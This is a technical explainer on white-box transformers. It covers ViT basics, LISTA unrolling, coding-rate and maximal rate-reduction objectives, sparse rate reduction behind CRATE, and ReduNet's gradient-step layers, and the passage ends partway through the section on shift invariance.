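# White-box transformers: ReduNet, CRATE and networks derived from rate reduction

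## Background: transformers, unrolled algorithms and the white-box claim

In this line of work, a white-box transformer is a neural network whose layers are derived from a stated mathematical objective. Engineers design most other networks by trying many arrangements of layers, keeping the ones that score well, and looking for explanations afterwards. ReduNet and CRATE, the two best-known white-box networks, start from an objective for the representation, meaning the vectors of numbers into which a network turns its input. The objective rewards vectors that fall into compact groups that lie far apart, and in CRATE it also rewards vectors whose entries are mostly zero. Each layer carries out one step of an algorithm that improves the representation according to this objective. The resulting CRATE architecture closely resembles a transformer, the architecture behind most current language and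 image models, so the ordinary transformer is the natural comparison.

### How a vision transformer classifies an image

Transformers began in machine translation. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied one to images with as few changes as possible and called the result the vision transformer (ViT).

The network first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 colour image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector of fixed length, called a token. In the "Base" model, this length also happens to be 768. The network then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for that place in the image, because the later layers could not otherwise distinguish a patch at the top left from one at the bottom right. It also puts an extra token,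 the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token does not correspond to a patch and starts out the same for every image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks (twelve in the Base model), each with an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention mixes the tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a similarity score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives the average of all the values under those weights:

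$$\mathrm{SA}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the short vectors. The Base model runs twelve such operations side by side, each with its own matrices and with $D_h = 64$. Each operation is called a head. One more learned matrix combines their outputs.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token from 768 to 3,072 entries, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to 768.

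Two further devices join these parts. Layer normalization (LN) rescales the entries of each token to a common mean and spread before each part. A skip connection then adds the part's output to its input:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

where MSA stands for the multi-head attention just described. Because of the skip connection, each part computes a correction to the tokens and leaves the rest of them in place. A step of gradient descent has the same shape, the current value plus a correction, and the white-box derivations lean on this resemblance.

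After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token, which has collected information from the patches through attention. A linear classifier multiplies this token by a matrix with one row per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a small MLP in the first phase of training and the linear classifier afterwards. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training images. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to find how the loss changes with each parameter, and an optimizer then adjusts all the parameters, 86 million in the Base model, to reduce the loss.

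This loss measures only how well the network predicts the label, so it doesn't directly constrain the tokens halfway through the network. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) criticized the usual practice for this in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*. They pointed out that deep networks can fit even random labels, and that it remains unclear how far the intermediate features capture whatever structure in the data makes classification possible.

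### Datasets, accuracy and model names

ImageNet, the usual benchmark, holds over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words. An annual contest began in 2010 on a subset of 1,000 categories, now called ImageNet-1K. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest worked. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the subset was split into 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Most of the experiments in that paper used the validation images as the test set, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues also scored their models on the validation labels.

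Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network ranks the correct class first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five ranked highest. The contest used the more lenient top-5 measure, and the winners' error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification track. The work on white-box networks reports top-1 accuracy.

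ImageNet-21K is the larger collection, with about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. A common recipe is to pre-train a network on it, replace the classifier with a new one that has 1,000 outputs, and then fine-tune the network (continue training it) on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K accuracies reported for two models can therefore reflect very different amounts of training data. This difference matters a good deal for transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that without strong regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training set), ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K alone were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. With larger training sets, the ViTs overtook them.

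Model names combine a size and a patch width in pixels. ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16 × 16 patches, and L/8 would be a Large model with 8 × 8 patches. Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation. For an image 224 pixels a side, a /32 model has 49 patch tokens, a /16 model 196 and a /8 model 784. Each halving of the patch width quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the number of token pairs that attention compares by about sixteen. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRATE-alpha, an enlarged version of CRATE. Pre-training its L/32 model took 2,652 core-hours on Google's TPU v3 chips, and pre-training its L/8 model took 35,511.

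The same size letter denotes different parameter counts in CRATE and ViT models. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CRATE, lists the counts for CRATE and the two smallest ViTs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the counts for the larger ViTs.

| Size | ViT parameters | CRATE parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.7 million | 6.1 million |
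| Small | 22.1 million | 13.1 million |
| Base | 86 million | 22.8 million |
| Large | 307 million | 77.6 million |
| Huge | 632 million | none listed |

CRATE-Base is about the size of ViT-Small. ViT-Base is nearly four times as large as CRATE-Base, so a comparison at similar parameter counts has to pair models with different size labels.

### Unrolling an algorithm into a network

Researchers were building network layers from the steps of an algorithm before the transformer existed. The first well-known example is a sparse coding network that Gregor and LeCun, then both at New York University, presented in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010).

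Sparse coding starts from a dictionary $D$, a matrix whose columns are patterns such as short edges at various angles. Given an input $X$, say a small image patch, the task is to rebuild $X$ from as few of these patterns as possible. The code $Z$ lists how much of each pattern to use, and the best code minimizes

$$E(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|X - DZ\|_2^2 + \lambda\|Z\|_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $Z$. It pushes these entries towards zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly.

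A standard method for this problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA. It starts from $Z = 0$ and repeats

$$Z \leftarrow h_{\lambda/L}\!\left(Z - \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top(DZ - X)\right).$$

Inside the brackets is a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error, with a constant $L$ large enough to keep the step safe. The function $h_\theta$ then moves every entry towards zero by $\theta$ and sets to exactly zero any entry that was already smaller than that. Collecting terms gives

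$$Z \leftarrow h_\theta(WX + SZ), \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top, \qquad S = I - \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top D .$$

In this form, one iteration is recognisably a neural-network layer, with matrix multiplications, an addition and a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. The matrix $S$ lets entries of the code suppress one another, for example when two patterns in the dictionary are nearly alike and either would explain the input. A single pass through $W$ cannot do this.

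Gregor and LeCun turned a small, fixed number of the algorithm's iterations into the layers of a network. They learned $W$, $S$ and $\theta$ instead of computing them from their formulas. For training, they took 10 × 10 pixel patches from photographs, computed the optimal code for each with a slower conventional algorithm, and used backpropagation to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and that code. They named the network LISTA, for learned ISTA. Researchers later called this way of building a network unrolled optimization.

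With a dictionary of 100 patterns, one LISTA iteration left an error of 1.50, while one iteration of FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, left an error of 21. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one LISTA iteration, and 35 with a dictionary of 400 patterns. A companion network unrolled coordinate descent, an algorithm that changes one entry of the code at a time. Using the network's codes after ten iterations, a simple classifier recognised handwritten digits with 2.32% error, compared with 2.15% for exact codes and 5.24% for codes from ten iterations of ordinary coordinate descent.

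Gregor and LeCun acknowledged a limitation of learning the matrices. The network is accurate for inputs like those it was trained on, but nothing guarantees that it approaches the true code when run for more steps than it was trained for. ISTA converges because $W$ and $S$ come from $D$. Once training has changed them independently, the layer still has the form of an ISTA step, but the argument that the step moves towards the minimum of $E$ no longer automatically applies. The same uncertainty applies to every trained network of this kind.

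### The forward pass and training

An unrolled network involves two optimizations that are easy to confuse. During the forward pass, the learned matrices stay fixed while each layer updates the representation, and each update is supposed to improve the chosen objective slightly. Training changes the matrices to reduce a loss averaged over many inputs.

In LISTA, the forward pass and training share a goal, since the network is trained to output the code that minimizes $E$. For CRATE, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues distinguish forward "optimization" from backward "learning" and give each its own criterion. In the forward pass, each layer first compresses the tokens towards a set of low-dimensional subspaces and then makes them sparser with respect to a dictionary. Both steps are derived from an objective called the sparse rate reduction. When trained for classification, however, CRATE passes its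 class token to a linear layer and minimizes cross-entropy, just as a ViT does. The sparse rate reduction shapes the architecture but does not appear in the loss. Training could in principle find matrices that make the layers good at classification but poor at improving the sparse rate reduction, so measurements are needed to check whether trained layers do what the derivation says they should.

A second difference from LISTA, which uses the same $S$ in every layer, is that CRATE learns new subspaces and a new dictionary for each layer. Its designers interpret these as a local model of the tokens arriving at that layer. Because the compression part of the objective is defined relative to the subspaces, each layer takes a step on its own version of the objective rather than on one fixed function.

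ReduNet, the earlier network, avoids much of this gap. Its designers compute the matrices directly from the training data, layer by layer in a forward pass, and treat backpropagation as optional fine-tuning.

### Who makes the white-box claim, and what it says

The work comes from Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, and more recently also at the University of Hong Kong, with collaborators at Columbia, Johns Hopkins, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and several other institutions. Yu, Chan and colleagues proposed the rate-reduction objective in June 2020, at first for training ordinary networks. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) merged the 2020 paper with a second manuscript and derived a whole network from the objective. It presented this network as a "white box", in contrast to architectures developed through years of trial and error.

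ReduNet did not scale. In a longer version of the CRATE paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that direct implementations had not been competitive on large real-world tasks. They addressed this in 2023 with CRATE, which added sparsity to the objective and replaced exact gradients with approximations that take less computation and resemble attention. CRATE-alpha followed in 2024 as a joint effort with researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who enlarged the sparse-coding part.

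The group has since put the programme into a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the second (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is dated 1 March 2026. In it, the group extends the thesis well beyond its own designs, arguing that convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers in general can all be interpreted as unrolled algorithms for compressing data.

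Yu and colleagues say that CRATE belongs to a family of networks "which are mathematically fully interpretable". The longer paper defines a white-box network as one in which "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", explaining that a layer approximates an incremental improvement of some desired objective. By that definition, whether a network is a white box depends on its derivation, including how good the approximations are. Yu and colleagues also say that the final learned representation becomes a white box, and they describe the trained model as significantly more interpretable than black-box transformers, with features that can separate an object from its background. These further claims are about what training produces, so a correct derivation of the layers would not by itself establish them.

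## The objective: measuring compression with coding rates

The derivations of ReduNet and CRATE start from an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors. The set contains one vector per training image in ReduNet and the tokens of a single image in CRATE. The vectors form the columns of a $d \times n$ matrix $Z$.

### The coding rate

Storing real numbers exactly would take infinitely many bits, so any practical code has to tolerate some error. The number of bits then depends on how the vectors are distributed, and as Chan and colleagues note, it is intractable to compute for most high-dimensional distributions. The Gaussian is one of the few exceptions. The coding rate therefore treats the columns of $Z$ as independent samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero:

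$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\right).$$

Here $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed distance between a vector and its stored copy. The matrix $ZZ^\top/n$ estimates the covariance, which describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are its eigenvalues (the variances along its principal directions), the formula becomes

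$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2/d}\right).$$

Each direction gets an equal share, $\varepsilon^2/d$, of the squared error. A direction with much more variance than this takes many bits to store, and one with much less takes almost none. Base-two logarithms give the rate in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, the unit used below. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

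The determinant in $R(Z)$ grows with the volume of the region over which the vectors spread. If we fill that region with balls of radius $\varepsilon$, we can store a vector within the allowed error by recording which ball it falls in. $R(Z)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of balls.

Besides the Gaussian assumption, the formula involves a second approximation. The formula comes from a 2007 paper by Yi Ma and three co-authors, who estimated the bits needed for the whole set as $\frac{n+d}{2}\log\det(\cdot)$, with the same matrix inside. Dividing by $n$ gives $R(Z)$ multiplied by $1 + d/n$. Chan and colleagues drop this factor because they take $n$ to be large. That is reasonable for thousands of images with 128 features each, but a Base vision transformer has 196 patch tokens of length 768, so the factor is nearly five. A constant factor doesn't change which arrangement has the highest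 rate, but it can matter when the objective subtracts one rate from another, because the two rates would have different factors.

### Rate reduction

Now suppose that every vector has a class label and that each class gets its own code. Let $Z_k$ hold the $n_k$ vectors of class $k$. The average cost per vector is

$$R^c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n_k\varepsilon^2}\,Z_kZ_k^\top\right).$$

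The weight $n_k/n$ is the share of vectors in class $k$. Yu and colleagues leave it out when they restate the formula in the long CRATE paper, so the average becomes a plain sum over classes.

The rate reduction is the difference,

$$\Delta R(Z) = R(Z) - R^c(Z).$$

This difference estimates how much less storage each vector needs once its class is known, not counting storage for the label. With the weights, the difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Z_kZ_k^\top/n_k$ is the same matrix for every class. The classes then spread in the same way, so separate codes save no storage. Chan and colleagues call the principle of maximizing this difference *maximal coding rate reduction*, or MCR².

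Four unit vectors in the plane, split into two classes of two, are enough to show how the measure behaves. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, the constant in $R$ is $2/(4 \times 0.5) = 1$, and the constant for each class is $2/(2 \times 0.5) = 2$.

If all four vectors coincide on the first axis, $ZZ^\top$ has diagonal entries 4 and 0, so $R = \frac12\ln(1+4) = \frac12\ln 5$. Each class matrix has diagonal entries 2 and 0, so each class contributes a determinant of $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, and $R^c$ is also $\frac12\ln 5$. If each class has its own axis, $ZZ^\top$ has diagonal entries 2 and 2, and $R$ rises to $\frac12\ln(3 \times 3) = \frac12\ln 9$. The classes are as compact as before, so $R^c$ does not change.

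| Arrangement of the four vectors | $R$ | $R^c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four coincide | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Each class has one vector on each axis | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each class has its own axis | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The middle row shows why a large overall spread is not enough. The vectors fill the plane, but so does each class, and the labels carry no information about direction.

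If each class lies along a single direction and the two directions form an angle $\theta$, the rate reduction is $\frac12\ln\frac{9 - 4\cos^2\theta}{5}$. At 60 degrees it is 0.24, about four-fifths of the maximum. At 180 degrees it is zero, because replacing a vector with its negative leaves $ZZ^\top$ unchanged. Two classes that point in opposite directions therefore count as occupying the same subspace, even though a linear classifier can easily separate them.

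The objective also depends on the length of the vectors. Making all four vectors ten times longer raises the best value from 0.29 to 2.31 without changing their arrangement. Any network could increase the objective this way, so Chan and colleagues fix the scale. They either put every vector on the unit sphere or require the squared entries of $Z_k$ to add up to $n_k$.

### What the best arrangement looks like

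Chan and colleagues proved what a maximum of the rate reduction looks like if the vectors can move freely. Their theorem fixes the scale of each class in the second of these ways and limits class $k$ to at most $d_k$ dimensions. It also needs enough room for all the classes, $d \ge \sum_k d_k$, and a small enough error:

$$\varepsilon^4 < \min_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{d^2}{d_k^2}.$$

Under these conditions, the classes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces at the maximum, and each class spreads almost evenly over all $d_k$ of its dimensions. The singular values of $Z_k$, which measure the spread along its principal directions, either all equal $\sqrt{n_k/d_k}$ or are equal except for one smaller value.

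The first step of the proof is to rotate each class as a whole. This doesn't change the class's own coding rate, so $R^c$ stays the same, while $R$ depends on how the classes overlap. For given class shapes, $R$ is highest when the subspaces are orthogonal. The second step is to divide a fixed total squared length among $d_k$ directions, separately for each class. As a direction receives more squared length, the gain rises faster at first and then levels off. The condition on $\varepsilon$ ensures that an equal share lies in the range where the gain levels off, and in that range a nearly even division is best.

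The group's experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, used $d = 128$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$. With these values, the error condition holds for class subspaces of up to 80 dimensions. The room condition is far stricter, allowing an average of only 12.8 dimensions per class.

The theorem requires someone to supply the limits $d_k$, which is awkward because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the true dimension of a class is hard to estimate. They suggest determining it by experiment. In *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the limits and replaced the fixed scale with a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|Z\|_F^2$, on the sum of squared entries. They proved that, for a small enough $\lambda$, every local maximum puts the classes on orthogonal subspaces, with equal singular values within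 each class. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a strict saddle, meaning that the objective curves upwards in some direction. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely avoids such points.

This result is strong for a function that is far from concave, but it constrains the angles between the subspaces more than their dimensions. At a local maximum, a class may have any number of dimensions that fits, including none, so setting every vector to zero also gives a local maximum. Global maxima fill the available space, but if the classes differ in size, they give dimensions to the smallest classes first, and the largest classes can shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues call this undesirable and suggest that a local maximum with a fairer division may be preferable.

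In the paper's simulation, gradient ascent ended at a local maximum that was not global. With 100 dimensions and classes of 30, 70, 40 and 60 vectors, it gave the classes 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions. By the theorem, a global maximum would have given them 30, 0, 40 and 30. The original version of the objective, which fixes the scale of each class, prevents any class from ending up with zero dimensions.

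### The contrast with neural collapse

Training with cross-entropy tends to produce a different geometry. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a pattern they named neural collapse, in which, late in training, the features of each class converge on a single point and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible. Once the overall mean is subtracted, these points form a regular simplex. For two classes, the simplex is a pair of opposite points, the arrangement whose rate reduction in the plane was zero.

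Chan and colleagues object to the loss of variation within a class. A network can tell an apple from an orange by colour alone, and cross-entropy does little to make it keep other information. They want the features to record the shape and the leaves as well, since a different task might depend on them.

The compression term alone would not achieve this, because a class takes fewer bits to store when it collapses to a point. The term $R$ has to counteract that collapse. The earlier example shows how if its four vectors have four dimensions instead of two, with the same $\varepsilon$. If each class collapses to a point and the two points are perpendicular, then $R = 1.61$ and $R^c = 1.10$, so the rate reduction is 0.51. If all four vectors are perpendicular to one another, each class spans a plane. The compression term $R^c$ worsens to 1.61, but $R$ rises to 2.20, so the rate reduction improves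 to 0.59.

Orthogonality alone would not produce this preference either. Chan and colleagues compare their objective with an earlier loss, orthogonal low-rank embedding, which uses sums of singular values instead of log-determinants. That loss reaches its maximum whenever the class subspaces are orthogonal, whatever their dimensions, and in practice it tends to give each class a single dimension.

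The contrast with neural collapse is less direct for CRATE. Yu and colleagues say their approach is at odds with neural collapse, but they also point out that the two usually concern different things. Neural collapse describes one feature vector per image, compared across a dataset, whereas CRATE's objective describes the many tokens within an image. Since CRATE's classifier is trained with cross-entropy, nothing in CRATE's derivation prevents the class tokens of similar images from collapsing to a point while the patch tokens stay spread out.

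### From class labels to learned subspaces

The patches of an image do not come with labels, so CRATE needs a compression term that works without them. Yu and colleagues assume that each token comes from one of $K$ low-dimensional Gaussians, without knowing which. The $k$-th Gaussian lies in a subspace described by a matrix $U_k$, whose $p$ columns are perpendicular vectors of length one. The product $U_k^\top Z$ gives the coordinates of every token within that subspace, and the new compression term adds up the cost of storing these coordinates:

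$$R^c(Z \mid U_1,\dots,U_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^\top Z) = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{p}{n\varepsilon^2}\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right).$$

The class labels belonged to a particular dataset and assigned each vector to exactly one group. The subspaces are instead parameters that the network learns and applies to any image, and a token may have a component in several of them. Every term includes every token, so the class weights disappear.

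This is a bigger change than it looks from the similar notation. Yu and colleagues describe the sum as an upper bound on the true coding rate, which they cannot compute because their model doesn't specify how the tokens of an image depend on one another. The bound depends on the tokens lying in the subspaces, apart from some noise. The formula does not enforce this, and a component that lies outside all the subspaces adds nothing to the sum.

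For fixed subspaces, the rate reduction can be higher for tokens that violate the model than for tokens that fit it. Suppose the four vectors are in three dimensions, $\varepsilon^2$ is still $0.5$, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the first two axes. With two vectors on each of these axes, which fits the model, the rate reduction is $\ln 4 - \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With all four vectors on the third axis, the compression term is zero and the rate reduction is $\frac12\ln 7 \approx 0.97$. The problem goes away if the subspaces together span the whole space, since no direction is then orthogonal to all of them.

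### Adding sparsity

Rotating all the vectors together leaves $R$ unchanged, because rotation doesn't change lengths or angles. If the subspaces rotate with them, $R^c$ stays the same too, so rate reduction doesn't depend on their shared orientation. Yu and colleagues want the subspaces to line up with the coordinate axes, so that each token has only a few nonzero entries. They argue that this makes the code more compact and easier to use in later processing.

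In the plane, the best arrangement put one class on each axis. Turning it by 45 degrees keeps the rate reduction at 0.29 but doubles the number of nonzero entries from four to eight. To distinguish the two cases, the objective needs a term that depends on the coordinates. The sparse rate reduction (SRR) adds one:

$$\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z = f(X)}\big[\,R(Z) - R^c(Z \mid U_1,\dots,U_K) - \lambda\|Z\|_0\,\big].$$

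Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is an input image, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images. $\|Z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $Z$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The count is hard to optimize because it jumps whenever an entry reaches zero, so Yu and colleagues usually replace it with $\|Z\|_1$, the sum of absolute values used in sparse coding. In the example, this sum is 4 when the classes lie on the axes and about 5.7 after the rotation, so both penalties are lower on the axes. They are not equivalent in general, because only the sum penalizes larger entries more.

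### Rate reduction as a loss for ordinary networks

These definitions do not involve layers. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes two uses of rate reduction. Some researchers unroll its optimization into an architecture, and others use it as a training loss for a network of their choice. Its use as a training loss came first, in the 2020 work on MCR².

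In the main experiment from that line of work, Chan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They changed its final layers to output a vector of length 128 and trained it to maximize the rate reduction, computed on batches of 1,000 images. To classify a test image, they fitted a subspace to the training features of each class and chose the class whose subspace was closest. They then repeated the training with a growing share of randomly corrupted labels and compared the results with those of the same network trained with cross-entropy.

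| Share of corrupted labels | Cross-entropy accuracy | Rate-reduction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| 40% | 72.4% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 84.3% |

The two losses perform almost equally well with clean labels, but rate reduction gains an advantage as the labels get worse. Chan and colleagues attribute this advantage to the loss compressing only the images with valid labels, though the subspace classifier may also contribute. To classify well, the method needs a batch that is large relative to the length of the feature vectors.

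The theorems on optima assume that the vectors can move independently. In a network they all depend on the same parameters, so training may not reach the predicted arrangement. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using plain MLPs on small, balanced subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four classes, the trained network reached an objective value of 215.61, which matches the theoretical maximum to two decimal places. The largest cosine between directions in two different class subspaces was 0.004, so the subspaces were almost orthogonal. These figures describe the training images and don't measure accuracy on new ones.

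The 2026 paper also proves that, near a local maximum, gradient ascent on free vectors shrinks the remaining gap by at least a constant factor at every step. Wang and colleagues caution that this result does not automatically extend to network parameters. One condition under which it does requires at least as many parameters as there are feature values in the whole training set. Their three-layer networks nevertheless showed the expected slow search followed by rapid convergence, after about 1,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,600 on CIFAR-10.

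The coding rate is also used in training without labels. DINO trains one network to match another network's output for different views of the same image. This training can fail if both networks learn to give every image the same output. SimDINO, a simplified version from 2025, adds a coding-rate term to the loss to keep the outputs spread out. The textbook by Buchanan and colleagues presents the simplified objective with a standard vision transformer.

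An ordinary network can learn orthogonal class subspaces from the loss, so they are not evidence of a white-box architecture. Chan and colleagues similarly considered the features of their ResNet more interpretable than before but the network itself still opaque, because nobody could explain why its particular layers should be able to optimize the rate reduction.

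## ReduNet: a network built layer by layer without backpropagation

The group developed ReduNet to address this opacity. Each layer performs one step of gradient ascent on the rate reduction, so the layers should improve the objective by construction. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, October 2020) presented a first version of the derivation. The 2021 ReduNet paper contains the full version and most of the experiments.

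### One layer as a gradient step

Let $Z$ hold the features of all $n$ training samples, and let $Z_k$ hold those of the $n_k$ samples in class $k$. With $\alpha = d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ and $\alpha_k = d/(n_k\varepsilon^2)$, the constants in the two coding rates, differentiating the rate reduction produces two kinds of matrix:

$$E = \alpha\,(I + \alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_k = \alpha_k\,(I + \alpha_k Z_kZ_k^\top)^{-1}.$$

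The expansion matrix $E$ comes from the rate of the whole set, which should grow. The compression matrices $C_1, \dots, C_K$ come from the rates of the classes, which should shrink. For a feature $z$ in class $k$, the gradient step is

$$z \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(z + \eta\,(Ez - \gamma_k C_k z)\big), \qquad \gamma_k = n_k/n,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{P}$ rescales the result to length one, as the objective requires.

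Both kinds of matrix have a meaning in terms of regression. Suppose we try to rebuild $z$ as a weighted combination $Zq$ of all the training features, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_q\;\alpha\|z - Zq\|_2^2 + \|q\|_2^2 .$$

This is ridge regression. As Chan and colleagues show, $Ez$ is exactly $\alpha$ times the residual, the part of $z$ that the combination does not reproduce. Adding it pushes $z$ towards directions in which the training features have small components. Similarly, $C_k z$ is $\alpha_k$ times the residual when the combination uses only the features of class $k$. Subtracting it removes some of what doesn't fit the class.

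In a direction where the features have variance $v$, $E$ multiplies a vector by $\alpha/(1 + vd/\varepsilon^2)$. This is close to zero, relative to $\alpha$, only if $v$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2/d$. So $E$ seems to be approximately a projection onto the directions that the features leave empty only if the features have large enough variance in the other directions. Chan and colleagues give the condition as having enough samples, but adding samples with the same variance doesn't change the ratio of $v$ to $\varepsilon^2/d$.

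Since $\gamma_k\alpha_k = \alpha$, the two residuals enter the step with equal weight, and we can rewrite it as

$$z \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(z + \eta\alpha\,(\hat z_k - \hat z)\big).$$

Each sample $z$ moves towards $\hat z_k$, its reconstruction from its own class, and away from $\hat z$, its reconstruction from the whole training set.

The four vectors from the previous section show the effect. The two vectors of the first class lie on the horizontal axis and those of the second class lie at 60 degrees above it, with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ as before, so $\alpha = 1$. For a vector in the first class, the reconstruction from its own class is $(0.80, 0)$, and the reconstruction from all four vectors is $(0.69, 0.11)$, which tilts towards the second class. The difference is $(0.11, -0.11)$, so the vector turns downwards, away from the second class. With $\eta = 0.5$, each class turns by 2.9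 degrees. The angle between them grows to 65.9 degrees, and the rate reduction rises from 0.235 to 0.255. Its maximum, at 90 degrees, is 0.294.

### Samples without a label

The step requires the class of $z$, which is unknown for a new image. Chan and colleagues estimate it from the residuals. If $z$ belongs to class $k$, the features of that class should reproduce it well, and $C_k z$ should be short. A softmax turns the lengths into probabilities:

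$$\hat\pi_k(z) = \frac{\exp(-\lambda\|C_k z\|)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-\lambda\|C_j z\|)}.$$

The layer for an unlabelled sample is then

$$z \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\Big(z + \eta\Big(Ez - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat\pi_k(z)\,C_k z\Big)\Big).$$

The layer multiplies $z$ by $E$ to get the expansion, and by each $C_k$ to get $K$ residuals. It uses the residuals' lengths to estimate the probability of each class, subtracts each residual in proportion to its class's estimated probability, and rescales the result. The next layer estimates the probabilities again from the rescaled result.

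The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the estimate favours one class over the others. Several of the experiments used $\lambda = 500$, which makes one class about 150 times as probable as another when their lengths differ by 0.01, so the softmax comes close to picking a single class. If it picks the wrong one, the layer moves the sample towards the wrong subspace, which can make the same mistake more likely in the next layer.

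This estimate and the rescaling are the layer's only nonlinear parts. If the classes were known, each layer would multiply every sample by a fixed matrix for its class and then rescale it. The layer has a skip connection, as in a ResNet, and $K+1$ parallel branches. Chan and colleagues compare the branches to those of ResNeXt, a ResNet variant, and to mixture-of-experts layers.

### Construction in a single forward pass

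Chan and colleagues start with the training vectors, scaled to length one, and use the formulas above to compute $E$ and the $C_k$ for the first layer. That layer moves all the training vectors, and their new positions determine the matrices for the second layer. They keep adding layers this way, without changing earlier ones, until more layers bring little improvement. After the last layer, a new sample is assigned to the class with the nearest subspace, as in the ResNet-18 experiment.

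The data determine the matrices, but the designer still chooses $\varepsilon$, $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the number of layers. Because the step size is fixed, the objective is not guaranteed to increase at every layer, although it did increase in the experiments.

The published algorithm computes the $C_k$ from the true labels but moves the training vectors with the softmax estimates, as it does new samples. A training vector therefore follows the exact gradient only if the softmax puts all its weight on the correct class. A later variant by Huang and colleagues, described below, also uses the true labels to move the training vectors. This makes the step exact for them, but a test vector with a wrong class estimate then receives an update that no training vector of its class received.

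### How shifts lead to convolutions

A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. Chan and colleagues build this invariance into ReduNet by placing every circularly shifted copy of a training image in the same class as the original. In a circular shift, pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

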